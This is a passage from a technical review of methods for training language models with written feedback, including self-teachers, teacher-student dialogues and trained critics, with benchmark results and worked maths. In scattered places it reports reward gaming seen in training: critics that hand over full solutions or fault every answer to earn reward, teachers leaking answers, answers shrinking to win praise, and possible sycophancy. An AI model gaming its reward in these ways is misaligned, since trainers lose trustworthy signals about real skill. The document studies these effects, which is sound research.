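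After five hours of training on science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B, against 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for GRPO. With Olmo3-7B the figures were 71.9, 68.8 and 62.7. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2 against SDPO's 46.7, a difference of about two problems. Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on 738 mathematics problems selected as extremely hard, giving the self-teacher the reference solutions. GRPO brought no improvement, and imitating the solutions mostly made the models worse. On AIME 2025, DistIL raised Qwen3-4B from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent, while the model scored 49.6 with SDPO.

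These results support DistIL as a modest improvement on SDPO, but the experiments used correct answers, execution logs and reference solutions as feedback, not a critic's written comments.

### When a full solution is too much

A self-teacher that sees a complete solution can make a model worse at tasks that take many steps. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench, where a model handles retail customers' requests by calling tools, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one version, the self-teacher saw, at every turn, another model's successful run of the same task. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 27.2 to 22.5 per cent on τ-bench and from 21.8 to 17.4 per cent on WebShop. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B also got worse on both. Each result comes from a single training run, but performance dropped in every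 test.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the self-teacher rewarding actions that match the demonstration, even when the agent's own conversation has gone differently. For instance, a demonstration might include a lookup that makes sense only after the customer has given an email address. Complete solutions helped in SDPO, perhaps because its tasks have a single turn, so the situations can't diverge in this way, and because the policy itself generated the solutions.

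Their alternative, HINT, gives the self-teacher short comments. After each run, the policy reads the whole conversation and its outcome, then writes a diagnosis of each turn. The self-teacher then rescores each original action. It sees the diagnosis for that turn, the tool's reply and the final outcome, but no later actions.

| Training, Qwen3-4B | τ-bench retail (% solved) | WebShop (% solved) |
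|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Self-teacher sees a demonstration | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Self-teacher sees the tool's reply | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| Imitating the corrections in the diagnoses | 29.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 |

HINT used one run per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and took about half the GPU time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its lead on τ-bench is small.

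The diagnoses helped by directing the training signal at the actual mistake. In one run, the agent invented a customer's name and looked it up, and the tool found no such user. A self-teacher that saw only this result mainly penalized the customer's name, but with the diagnosis it penalized making the call at all. Across all turns with a wrong tool call, the diagnoses raised the share of the training signal on the tool's name from 2.2 to 37.6 per cent.

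The method does not need especially good diagnoses. One of the researchers checked 75 of them and judged 59 per cent correct, 9 per cent partly correct, 17 per cent wrong and 15 per cent useless. In HINT, a bad diagnosis only distorts the self-teacher's probabilities for one turn, whereas imitating the suggested corrections makes every wrong correction a training target.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

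*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* trains a feedback-conditional policy, which receives feedback before it answers. To create the training data, a model answers a question and a critic comments on the answer. The policy then learns to produce that answer when given the comment followed by the question. At inference, the policy receives praise, such as a comment that the answer is correct and clear, followed by the user's question.

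If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic responds to answer $y$ with comment $c$, the ideal result follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the original model is right 20 per cent of the time, and the critic praises 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. When conditioned on praise, the policy should be right with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. In practice the gain from this stage was small. With GPT-5-nano as the critic, Qwen2.5-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent, while fine-tuning on correct answers gave 30.4. In a second stage, the policy answers while conditioned on praise, gets a new comment, and trains on that answer and comment. This raised the average to 38.7 per cent, compared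 with 38.4 for GRPO using scores from the same critic.

The method therefore matches a scalar reward without using one in the loss, but it still uses one to select the training data. The researchers selected the praise by its accompanying score, and for the first stage they chose one correct and one incorrect answer per question.

In the second stage, some of the praise mentioned conciseness. Short answers earned more of this praise, so the answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments on length.

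The policy attends to the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500 it scored 68.5 per cent after praise and 17.1 per cent after a comment calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. But it writes an answer that matches the comment's description, so criticism makes its answer worse. A policy that revises has to learn to write a better answer after criticism.

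## Training a model to use feedback in a dialogue

Two Google DeepMind papers from February 2026 train a model to answer better after criticism, as a skill worth having in itself rather than a step toward better first answers. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, name their method after a term from psychology for learning how to learn from other people. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call theirs Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL²F. All five people who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, and the two methods are nearly the same.

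### From a solved problem to a dialogue

Both methods start from problems whose answers a verifier can check. The policy, now called the student, tries to solve one. If the verifier rejects the answer, a teacher writes a comment and the student tries again. The dialogue receives a reward only if the student gets the right answer within the turn limit.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it is given information that the student lacks. In mathematics this is the reference solution or the final answer, and in programming it is the output of tests run on the student's code. The teacher is prompted to explain what went wrong without revealing the answer. Any collection of solved problems can therefore supply training dialogues without a human critic or a stronger model.

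Let $c_t$ be the problem and the conversation up to the student's turn $t$, and let $k$ be the privileged information. The student's message $u_t$ and the teacher's comment $f_t$ come from

$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad f_t \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid c_t, u_t, k).$$

The student learns about $k$ only through the comments. Cook and colleagues train it with GRPO and treat each dialogue as one sample. For $G$ dialogues about the same problem, and leaving out refinements such as clipping, the update is

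$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t}).$$

The inner sum covers only the student's messages. The teacher's weights are frozen, so its comments enter the update only as part of the context $c_{i,t}$.

Cook and colleagues used eight dialogues per problem, up to four turns each, and a discount of 0.7 per turn. If a correct first answer is worth 1, a correct second answer is worth 0.7 and a correct fourth answer 0.34. Suppose all eight first answers to a problem are wrong, one dialogue succeeds on the second turn, another on the fourth, and six fail. The advantages are +2.35 for the dialogue that succeeds on the second turn, +0.88 for the one that succeeds on the fourth, and −0.54 for each failure. With ordinary GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from those eight first answers.

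The advantage applies to everything the student wrote in a dialogue, so when the student succeeds quickly after a wrong first answer, the update also reinforces that wrong answer. The update discourages similar first answers in failed dialogues, which offsets some of this effect. Cook and colleagues leave rewards for individual turns to future work.

This objective closely resembles the multi-turn GRPO that Song and colleagues used as a baseline. They focused mainly on first answers, which multi-turn GRPO seldom improved. The DeepMind papers measure results in the later turns.

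### Why this is learning to learn

During a dialogue, the student's weights stay fixed, so it can improve only by using what it has read. Between dialogues, reinforcement learning changes the weights. Researchers call these two processes the inner and outer loops of meta-learning. The outer loop trains the student to improve within a dialogue, so over many problems the student should get better at using comments to reach correct answers.

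The habit of finding the step a hint refers to and redoing the work from there can carry over to new problems. The content of any one hint is of little use elsewhere, since a hint about a differential equation won't help with a problem about prime numbers. General mathematical skill can also carry over, so these experiments need controls.

The name RL²F alludes to RL², a 2016 method in which a network receives the rewards of its earlier attempts as input and learns to adapt its behaviour without changing its weights. A teacher's comment provides similar information, because it arrives only after an answer that earned no reward, and it also gives a reason for the failure. Many other meta-learning methods update weights in the inner loop as well, and then have to differentiate through those updates. In RL²F, the inner loop consists of reading comments and writing answers, so an ordinary policy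 gradient is enough.

However, the model loses what it learned from the feedback when the conversation ends. Klissarov and colleagues list turning such lessons into lasting knowledge as an unsolved problem.

### What the teacher knows and gives away

If the teacher revealed the answer, the student could earn the reward by copying it. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this in dialogues with untrained students. They searched each comment for the solution and asked a language model, given the question and solution, whether the comment revealed it. These checks flagged 0.3 per cent of cases. If that is the rate per comment, and leaks are independent, about 3 per cent of dialogues with nine comments would contain at least one leak.

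In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of dialogue with open models and found leaks in up to 5 per cent of comments. Teachers that had seen the answer or the solution leaked more often than those that had seen neither. If 5 per cent of comments contained a leak, 37 per cent of dialogues with nine comments would contain at least one.

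A teacher can also give away most of the solution without stating the answer. In a dialogue from Cupiał and colleagues, the student has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. It correctly infers that the output contains four copies of a shape arranged in a cross, but it rotates some of them incorrectly. The teacher then lists the correct rotation for every copy. The puzzle is meant to test whether the student can infer the rule, but the teacher has supplied the rest of it, and the student only has to draw the grid.

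Training could make leaks more common, because a student that learned to get the answer from its teacher would earn more reward. Cook and colleagues intend the student to become proactive in extracting information, and the reward doesn't distinguish a helpful hint from an answer. The 0.3 per cent figure comes from untrained students, so it can't show whether training increases leaks.

Showing a teacher the answer can help much more on some tasks than on others. Cupiał and colleagues tested this with four Gemma 4 models, without further training, each acting as both student and teacher. On Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages, showing the teacher the answer raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. On ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, the share rose only from 36.2 to 40.8 per cent.

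In olympiad mathematics, giving the teacher the final answer raised accuracy, averaged over the ten attempts, from 42.8 to 47.5 per cent, and giving it the full solution raised accuracy to 47.1 per cent. In programming, where the teacher already saw test results, a reference solution raised the same average only from 54.7 to 55.6 per cent. The answer seems to help most when the teacher could not have found the mistake without it.

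### What social meta-learning improved

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on 2,000 olympiad mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 500 others. They compared two ways of learning from dialogues. In the supervised version, the untrained student held dialogues with the teacher, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on its own messages from the successful dialogues. In the online version, they used GRPO to update the student as it produced new dialogues.

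Online training worked much better than supervised fine-tuning. Cook and colleagues note that other studies have also found that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation. A gap is to be expected here because fine-tuning on a successful dialogue teaches the student to imitate its failed attempts along with the final correct one, and the student learns nothing from failed dialogues. The supervised version used only one round of data, so further rounds might have narrowed the gap.

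The online training dialogues had at most four turns, but at test time the student kept improving for up to ten turns. In the supervised version, training on dialogues of up to ten turns gave about the same result as training on dialogues of up to four. Short dialogues therefore seem to be enough for training, which saves a good deal of computation.

The main control was ordinary single-turn GRPO. Eight dialogues of up to four turns contain at most 32 answers, so Cook and colleagues also ran this control with 32 answers per problem, four times the usual number. The control's first answers were about as good as those of the model trained on dialogues, but it fell further behind with each round of feedback. Klissarov and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH with RL²F. Models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning or fine-tuned on solutions matched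 the RL²F model's first answers but not its later ones.

These controls rule out two simple explanations. If training on dialogues had only made the model better at mathematics, its first answers should have been better too, but they were not. Its advantage also did not come from sampling more answers in training, since the larger control had at least as many.

### Learning to try again

The controls do not rule out that the student learned to make better second attempts regardless of what the teacher wrote. Unlike single-turn training, training on dialogues includes practice at trying again after a failure. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind HINT) measured how much this practice helps. They trained small models with PPO on mathematics problems, and the only feedback after a wrong answer was a request to try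 again.

With five attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-3B solved 88.5 per cent after this training, compared with 79.7 per cent after single-turn training. The 1.5B and 7B versions gained 8.8 and 7.9 points. A policy can therefore improve considerably over several turns without reading a critique.

Single-turn training is also a weak baseline for this kind of test. When Liu and colleagues looked at problems that a single-turn policy had failed five times in a row, they found that in about 70 per cent of cases it had given the same wrong answer every time. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on a few answers. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, two independent samples agree with probability

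$$\mathrm{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2 \geq e^{-H(q)},$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. A policy that gives one answer 90 per cent of the time will produce the same answer twice in at least 81 per cent of pairs. Merely learning to avoid answers that have already failed would help such a policy.

Neither DeepMind paper reports a multi-turn control run in which every comment is just "try again", so it is unclear how much of the widening gap comes from using the comments.

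A different measurement by Cook and colleagues suggests that the content of the comments does matter. After each comment, they computed the model's loss on the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer more probability. Over the conversation, the loss fell for a trained model but showed no clear trend for the untrained one. Ruling out failed answers could lower the loss somewhat, but an informative comment can lower it much more. The trained model had been fine-tuned on successful ten-turn dialogues, so the result does not apply directly to the better model, which was trained online.

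### RL²F on larger models

Before training any large model, Klissarov and colleagues tested how well the leading models of 2025 used feedback. They gave hard problems in mathematics, programming, abstract reasoning and language to OpenAI's GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5, with a teacher commenting after each failed attempt. Larger models generally did better. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, even on HardMath2, where their first answers were almost equally accurate. But all the models left many problems unsolved after several comments. Developers have since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any attempt so far was correct, so retries alone could raise the score.

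Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of mathematics problems harder than Omni-MATH. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate course, the trained model nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro after several rounds of feedback. Single-turn reinforcement learning helped only slightly. One might have expected Flash to gain little from practice with a teacher, because it already reasons at length before it answers and often criticises its own work as it does so.

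Pro had no RL²F training, and both models received comments from an informed teacher. The result shows that training can make up for a large difference in size when good feedback is available, but Flash might not solve the problems as well as Pro without that feedback.

### In-context plasticity

One HardMath2 problem asks how solutions of

$$\partial_t u + u^2\,\partial_x u = \partial_{xx} u - (x-t)^{-2}$$

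behave when $x - t$ is large. Before training, Flash answered $-1/(x-t)$, which describes a solution that fades to zero. The teacher replied that the mistake probably lay in assuming the solution was small. Flash considered the objection in its reasoning, decided "I think I should stick with my answer", and gave the same answer. After another comment it repeated the answer without any reasoning at all.

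The trained Flash started with the same wrong answer. When it was told that the solution need not tend to zero, it tried the constant $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, which was also wrong. After a second comment, it considered solutions that approach 1 and found the correct answer, $1 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$.

The mathematics behind this answer is short. With $\xi = x-t$ and $u = U(\xi)$, integrating the equation once gives

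$$U' = \tfrac13 U^3 - U + C - \tfrac{1}{\xi}.$$

For $C = 2/3$, the right-hand side is $(U-1)^2(U+2)/3 - 1/\xi$. Near $U = 1$ the first term is about $(U-1)^2$, and it balances $1/\xi$ when $U \approx 1 + 1/\sqrt{\xi}$.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the untrained model may lack in-context plasticity. In neural network research, plasticity usually means a network's ability to keep changing its predictions as training updates the weights. In-context plasticity is the same ability within a conversation, where the weights are fixed and new information arrives as text.

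The transcripts illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because the two models received different comments. The second comment to the untrained model advised it to add a correction whose second derivative would cancel a term in $(x-t)^{-3}$. Taken literally, that correction is $1/(x-t)$, which would cancel the model's whole answer and leave zero. The model ignored the advice and repeated its answer, but the advice did not lead toward the correct solution either. In another pair of transcripts, the teacher told the trained model exactly which term was wrong, while its first comment to the untrained model mostly confirmed correct parts of the solution. A fairer test would give both models the same failed attempt and the same comment, then count how often each changed its answer and how often the new answer was correct.

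Changing an answer is only useful if the comment is right, and Klissarov and colleagues raise the possibility that their training encourages sycophancy.

### Predicting the teacher

A model trained to use comments still needs someone to write them. To remove this need, Klissarov and colleagues also train the student to predict the teacher's comments without the privileged information the teacher had when writing them. As in RLTF-FM, an additional loss trains the student to give the teacher's actual words a high probability.

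To do well, the model must predict what someone who knew the solution would say about a wrong attempt. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to learning a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, with the teacher as the environment. At test time the model alternates between the two roles, answering, criticising its answer and revising it. Song and colleagues also let their RLTF-FM policy refine its answers this way.

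After this training, the model gained much more from self-criticism, and it did better with its own critiques than with comments from a teacher that had privileged information. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an outside critic prevents the unproductive loops that biased self-criticism can cause. This could explain why self-criticism improved, but not why it helped more than the teacher's comments. Those comments may have helped less because the teacher has to withhold the answer, whereas a model criticising itself may suggest any correction it can think of. Predicting critiques may also have made the model better at solving the problems, as it did for RLTF-FM in several puzzles.

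The loss cannot supply knowledge that the model has no way to infer. Its ideal solution averages over what the teacher might have known:

$$\pi^*(f \mid c, u) = \sum_k p(k \mid c, u)\,\pi_T(f \mid c, u, k).$$

Suppose that, judging from the attempt alone, the error is in step 2 with probability 0.6 and in step 4 with probability 0.4. The ideal predictor would place the error in step 2 in 60 per cent of its critiques and in step 4 in the rest. Each critique would be worded as confidently as one from a teacher who has the solution.

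Another limitation is that the teacher comments only on wrong answers, so its comments contain no examples of approval. Without a verifier, the model would need some other way to decide when to stop revising.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a related idea to conversations with users. An assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user would reply, and can revise the draft before showing it. The predicted reply may be a correction, a request for clarification or an acceptance, so this model does learn to predict approval. Because the user replies only to the final draft, the researchers afterwards ask a simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft, and use that reply as the training target.

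### Learning to ask questions

A student can also ask for feedback, but training on dialogues gives it little reason to, because a guess might be right and a wrong one brings a helpful comment anyway. Suppose two turns remain, a guess is right 10 per cent of the time, and the next answer after a failed guess and a comment is right 30 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.7, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.29. Asking a question uses up the first turn, so it has a higher expected reward only if the teacher's reply raises the success rate of the next answer above 41 per cent.

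Cook and colleagues found that the student model began to ask questions only slowly during reinforcement learning, so they added a supervised stage beforehand, called Q-priming. While collecting dialogues for this stage, they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with questions, with probability $0.75^t$ on turn $t$ (75 per cent on the first turn and 32 per cent on the fourth). To get informative questions, they showed the student its earlier attempt and the teacher's privileged information when asking it to write them. Fine-tuning then taught the student to ask such questions without seeing that information.

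The model kept asking questions throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, and it solved more Omni-MATH problems than a model whose supervised training data had no added questions.

Cook and colleagues also tested the model on problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. After Q-priming and reinforcement learning, it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as before training. Because this comparison covers both stages, it doesn't show how much of the change came from Q-priming. The model's teacher in training also knew the solution, whereas a user who asks for help often can't answer a question about the method.

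### Tasks without a verifier

In both methods the verifier supplies the reward, ends the dialogue and determines when the teacher speaks. This provides an objective measure of success, but it restricts training to tasks with a right answer. An essay can improve in one respect and get worse in another, and a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole dialogue can't measure whether a revision kept what was already good. Cook and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to need more nuanced reward models. Their experiments also assume the goal stays the same throughout a conversation, although users often change their minds once they see a draft.

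Klissarov and colleagues use one example of this open-ended kind to motivate their work. A user reads a long explanation of an arithmetic problem and writes "be concise". One model shortens the explanation, while another promises to be concise from now on and leaves the explanation as it was. The second model has misunderstood the request. But a verifier that checked only the arithmetic would accept its original explanation, and the dialogue would end before the user could object.

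## Training the critic on the revisions it causes

In the DeepMind dialogues, the student learns while the teacher's weights stay fixed. Other methods train the critic instead, using the revisions that its critiques lead to. When the critic $\kappa_\phi$ writes a critique $c$ of a first answer $y_0$, the score of the revision $y_1$ sets the advantage of the critique:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(c)\,\nabla_\phi \log \kappa_\phi(c \mid x, y_0)\right].$$

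This is the usual policy gradient, applied to a critique instead of an answer. RL4F (Akyürek et al., 2023) was an early method of this kind. Its critic was first trained to imitate critiques written by people or programs, then trained with reinforcement learning to improve a frozen policy's revisions.

The simplest reward is the revision's score, $R(x, y_1)$. An alternative is the gain over the first answer, $R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)$, which is zero when the revision leaves a correct answer alone. Both rewards give the same advantages when GRPO compares several critiques of the same first answer, because $R(x, y_0)$ is the same for all of them and cancels out.

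### Earning the reward without good criticism

A critic can earn either reward by solving the problem itself. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on mathematics, and after a few hundred steps it increasingly supplied solutions for the policy to follow. A correct solution that the policy always copies earns the maximum reward of 1, whereas a hint leaves some chance of failure. Withholding the reference solution doesn't stop the critic from supplying answers, because it can work them out itself. The problem is less serious when the policy still has to gather information that the critic has not seen.

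A critic can also earn a good reward without learning to recognise mistakes. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics problems. With either of the simple rewards, the critic became too cautious, and the policy spoiled fewer correct answers but corrected hardly any more of the wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for preserving a correct one and 0 otherwise. This critic was too aggressive, and the policy corrected more wrong answers but still spoiled correct ones.

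A small calculation suggests why. Suppose 66 per cent of first answers are correct and the critic cannot tell which. Nothing changes if it approves every answer, but if it faults every answer, the policy corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and makes 30 per cent of the correct ones wrong.

| Critic's habit | Average score of revisions | Average reward with 1, 0.2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
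| Fault every answer | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The first reward favours constant approval and the second favours constant fault-finding, and neither habit requires the critic to judge an answer.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer agrees with the verifier and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is the revision's score plus 0.2 times the verdict reward, with a KL penalty that keeps the critic close to the first-stage model. With Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and critic, accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 9.0 points from first answer to revision. That figure has no retry baseline, so a better measure of the method is its 3.9-point lead over a critic trained with GRPO on revision outcomes alone.

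*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also combines two rewards, but the second depends on the first. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. It earns the second reward only when it correctly identifies an answer as wrong, and that reward equals the fraction of the policy's revisions that are correct.

Their results show that a critic can give mostly correct verdicts and still barely improve the answers. On AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-14B got 14.4 per cent of its first answers right, a critic fine-tuned on example critiques gave the correct verdict 80.6 per cent of the time, but its critiques raised accuracy only to 15.0 per cent. The verdict figure may overstate the critic's skill, since on an ordinary sample of these answers, calling every one wrong would be correct 85.6 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised accuracy after revision to 18.5 per cent, and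 a further stage that included the revision reward raised it to 21.2 per cent. With a stronger model that reasons at length, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on two other benchmarks.

Both methods need a verifier during training. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace it with a judge that compares answers, so their method, RCO, also works for dialogue and summaries. The policy writes five revisions from each critique, and the critique's reward is the share that the judge prefers to the first answer, with ties counting half. If $p$ is the original critic and $u(c)$ is this share, training moves the critic toward

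$$p^*(c \mid x, y_0) \propto p(c \mid x, y_0)\,e^{u(c)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ favours the best critiques more strongly.

With Llama 3 8B as the critic, RCO raised the preference score of revisions from 75.8 to 84.3 per cent. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques lowered the score to 72.9, barely above the 72.6 that the policies scored when they revised without any critique.

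### Fitting the critic to one policy

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that a critique's usefulness depends on the policy that has to act on it. They first varied the sizes of the critic and the policy separately on a writing benchmark. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these improved the same policy's revisions only slightly more than smaller critics' critiques did. Larger policies gained much more than smaller ones from identical critiques.

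Their reward, TAIScore, therefore depends on the whole exchange. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the instruction. Its overall score, from 1 to 10, is the critic's reward.

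Kim and colleagues say that a reward for the outcome alone does not show whether the critique caused the improvement. GRPO makes this less of a problem by comparing critiques of the same first answer, so any improvement that would have happened anyway adds the same amount to each one's expected reward. But each critique gets only one revision, so luck can easily hide a difference between two critiques. A judge that checks whether the policy followed the critique may reduce this noise. The outcome reward also credits a critique for prompting a useful change that it did not suggest.

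To test the critics, Kim and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-8B revise the same first answers, which scored 72.33 on WritingBench, with different critiques.

| Critique | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic | 1.01 |
| TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of its critique | 1.90 |
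| 8B critic rewarded for the outcome | 2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

About a third of the best gain came without any critique. Critiquing a different answer gives the policy text with the right style but the wrong content, and this worked poorly, which is strong evidence that the policy used the content of the critiques.

Kim and colleagues then train the policy with DPO to prefer the successful revisions to its first answers, and repeat both steps for three rounds so that the critic can adapt to the changed policy. The policy's first answers then scored 76.72, compared with 75.96 when they trained the critic once and then the policy, and 75.63 with the critic rewarded for the outcome. These gaps are small, and the reported variation comes from repeated sampling of one trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. In a blind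 comparison on 50 prompts, however, human judges preferred the alternating version 36 times and the other 5 times, and most of the rest were ties.

### When a critic goes stale

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, make a related case for updating the critic (they are not the MulFeRL group). A policy early in training makes crude mistakes, such as misusing a shopping site's search page. Later its mistakes are subtler, and a critic suited to the early ones has little left to offer. Their method, ECHO, updates both models on the same data. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the policy tries again with each. The eight new scores train the policy, while the critic's reward is

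$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = 0.1,$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the first attempt and $s_1$ the score of the new one. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29 and going from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05, so the critic has a reason to look for the last faults in a good attempt. As with the simple gain, $s_0$ cancels when all eight critiques concern the same attempt. The logarithm still gives extra weight to new attempts that come close to a perfect score. It makes no difference where the score is only 0 or 1.

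Critiques became more specific during training. On WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent, while the share that pinpointed a specific error rose from 13 to 42 per cent. Without an evolving critic, Qwen3-4B's final score fell from 90.0 to 83.6 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 68.6 on SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where plain GRPO reached 79.1. Li and colleagues attribute these drops to the critic becoming stale. But they appear to have frozen the critic from the start, in which case it never learned the task. Freezing it midway through training would have been a cleaner test of staleness.

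In their advisor study, Polezhaev and colleagues train a critic with a method called Caddie. It stops an agent at a random step of a task, samples 16 critiques from the critic, and lets the agent finish the task once after each. The critic is rewarded when the agent succeeds. In the main experiments, the agent and critic both started as Qwen3-4B, and only the critic was trained. The agent answered questions from MuSiQue, which require combining two to four facts, by searching 20 passages supplied with each question. The critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent.

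In a separate experiment, they trained the agent on the task until it stopped improving, at 49.7 per cent. The old critic then added only 2.0 points, but a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. This is good evidence that a critic can lose most of its value as the agent learns. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of using attached passages, the old critic added 4.8 points and the new one 3.7. That difference is well within the noise, but the new critic had trained only with attached passages.

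### A critic that works for new policies

A critic fitted closely to one policy can still help train another. Kim and colleagues fitted critics to three policies and used each critic to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic fitted to Qwen3-8B raised the model's score by 3.63 points. Critics fitted to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B provided most of that benefit, raising the score by 2.75 and 2.29 points, even though Llama is from a different model family.

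Polezhaev and colleagues found wider transfer. They tested the critics trained with Qwen3-4B on three models that had not been used in the training. Each model could ask for advice up to three times per question. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors of about 2 to 3 points.

| Policy | Passages, no critic | Passages, untrained critic | Passages, trained critic | Wikipedia, no critic | Wikipedia, trained critic |
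|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |

With attached passages, the new models gained 9 to 13 points over having no critic. With Wikipedia, two of them gained less than one point. A 4B critic raised the score of Kimi K3, a much larger model, by 12 points, while critiques from an untrained copy of Kimi K3 lowered it to 30.2. But Kimi K3 also did worse without a critic than a 27B model did. Some of its failures may have occurred because the test allowed only 8,192 tokens of context and required an exact match with a reference answer. A critic could have fixed these failures by advising the model to stop searching and answer, without any insight into the question.

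The critic helped three unfamiliar models but did little for its own policy after that policy had been trained further. This may be because models without practice on MuSiQue share certain faults, such as stopping too early or searching too long, and training on the task removes them. The critic would then have learned to correct faults common to models new to the task, whatever their size.

None of this shows that a policy can use new critics. Let $V(\pi, \kappa)$ be the average score when policy $\pi$ works with critiques from critic $\kappa$. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic $\kappa^*$ and tested it with an unfamiliar policy $\pi'$, which measures

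$$V(\pi', \kappa^*) - V(\pi', \kappa_0),$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the untrained critic. To find out whether feedback-following transfers, one has to train a policy $\pi^*$ and test it with an unfamiliar critic $\kappa'$:

$$V(\pi^*, \kappa') - V(\pi_0, \kappa').$$

The first quantity can be large simply because the critic writes clear advice, which most language models can already follow. The second depends on how training changed the way the policy uses critiques, and no policy in Caddie's transfer tests had been trained with a critic.

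### Habits that only the pair shares

When the critic and the policy are trained together, the reward depends on their joint success, so they can earn it even if their critiques don't have their ordinary meaning. Suppose the policy makes two kinds of mistake, a wrong sign and a dropped term, and the critic has two comments, "check the sign" and "check the terms". If the critic swaps the comments and the policy learns the swap, the pair still earns the full reward. But with a new critic that used the comments normally, the policy would attempt the wrong repair every time.

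Such a complete reversal is unlikely, because both models start out knowing English and ECHO's KL penalty keeps them close to their starting behavior. It is more plausible that a policy might learn a subtler habit, such as acting only on the last sentence of a critique because its critic always puts the correction there. ECHO could produce habits like this, since it trains the policy on new attempts with the critique in the prompt. The method of Kim and colleagues is less likely to, because the policy's updates never include a critique, although the critic can still adapt to how that policy uses critiques.

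Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, couple the two models most tightly. They treat training as a bilevel problem, in which the critic chooses its feedback in anticipation of how the policy will adapt:

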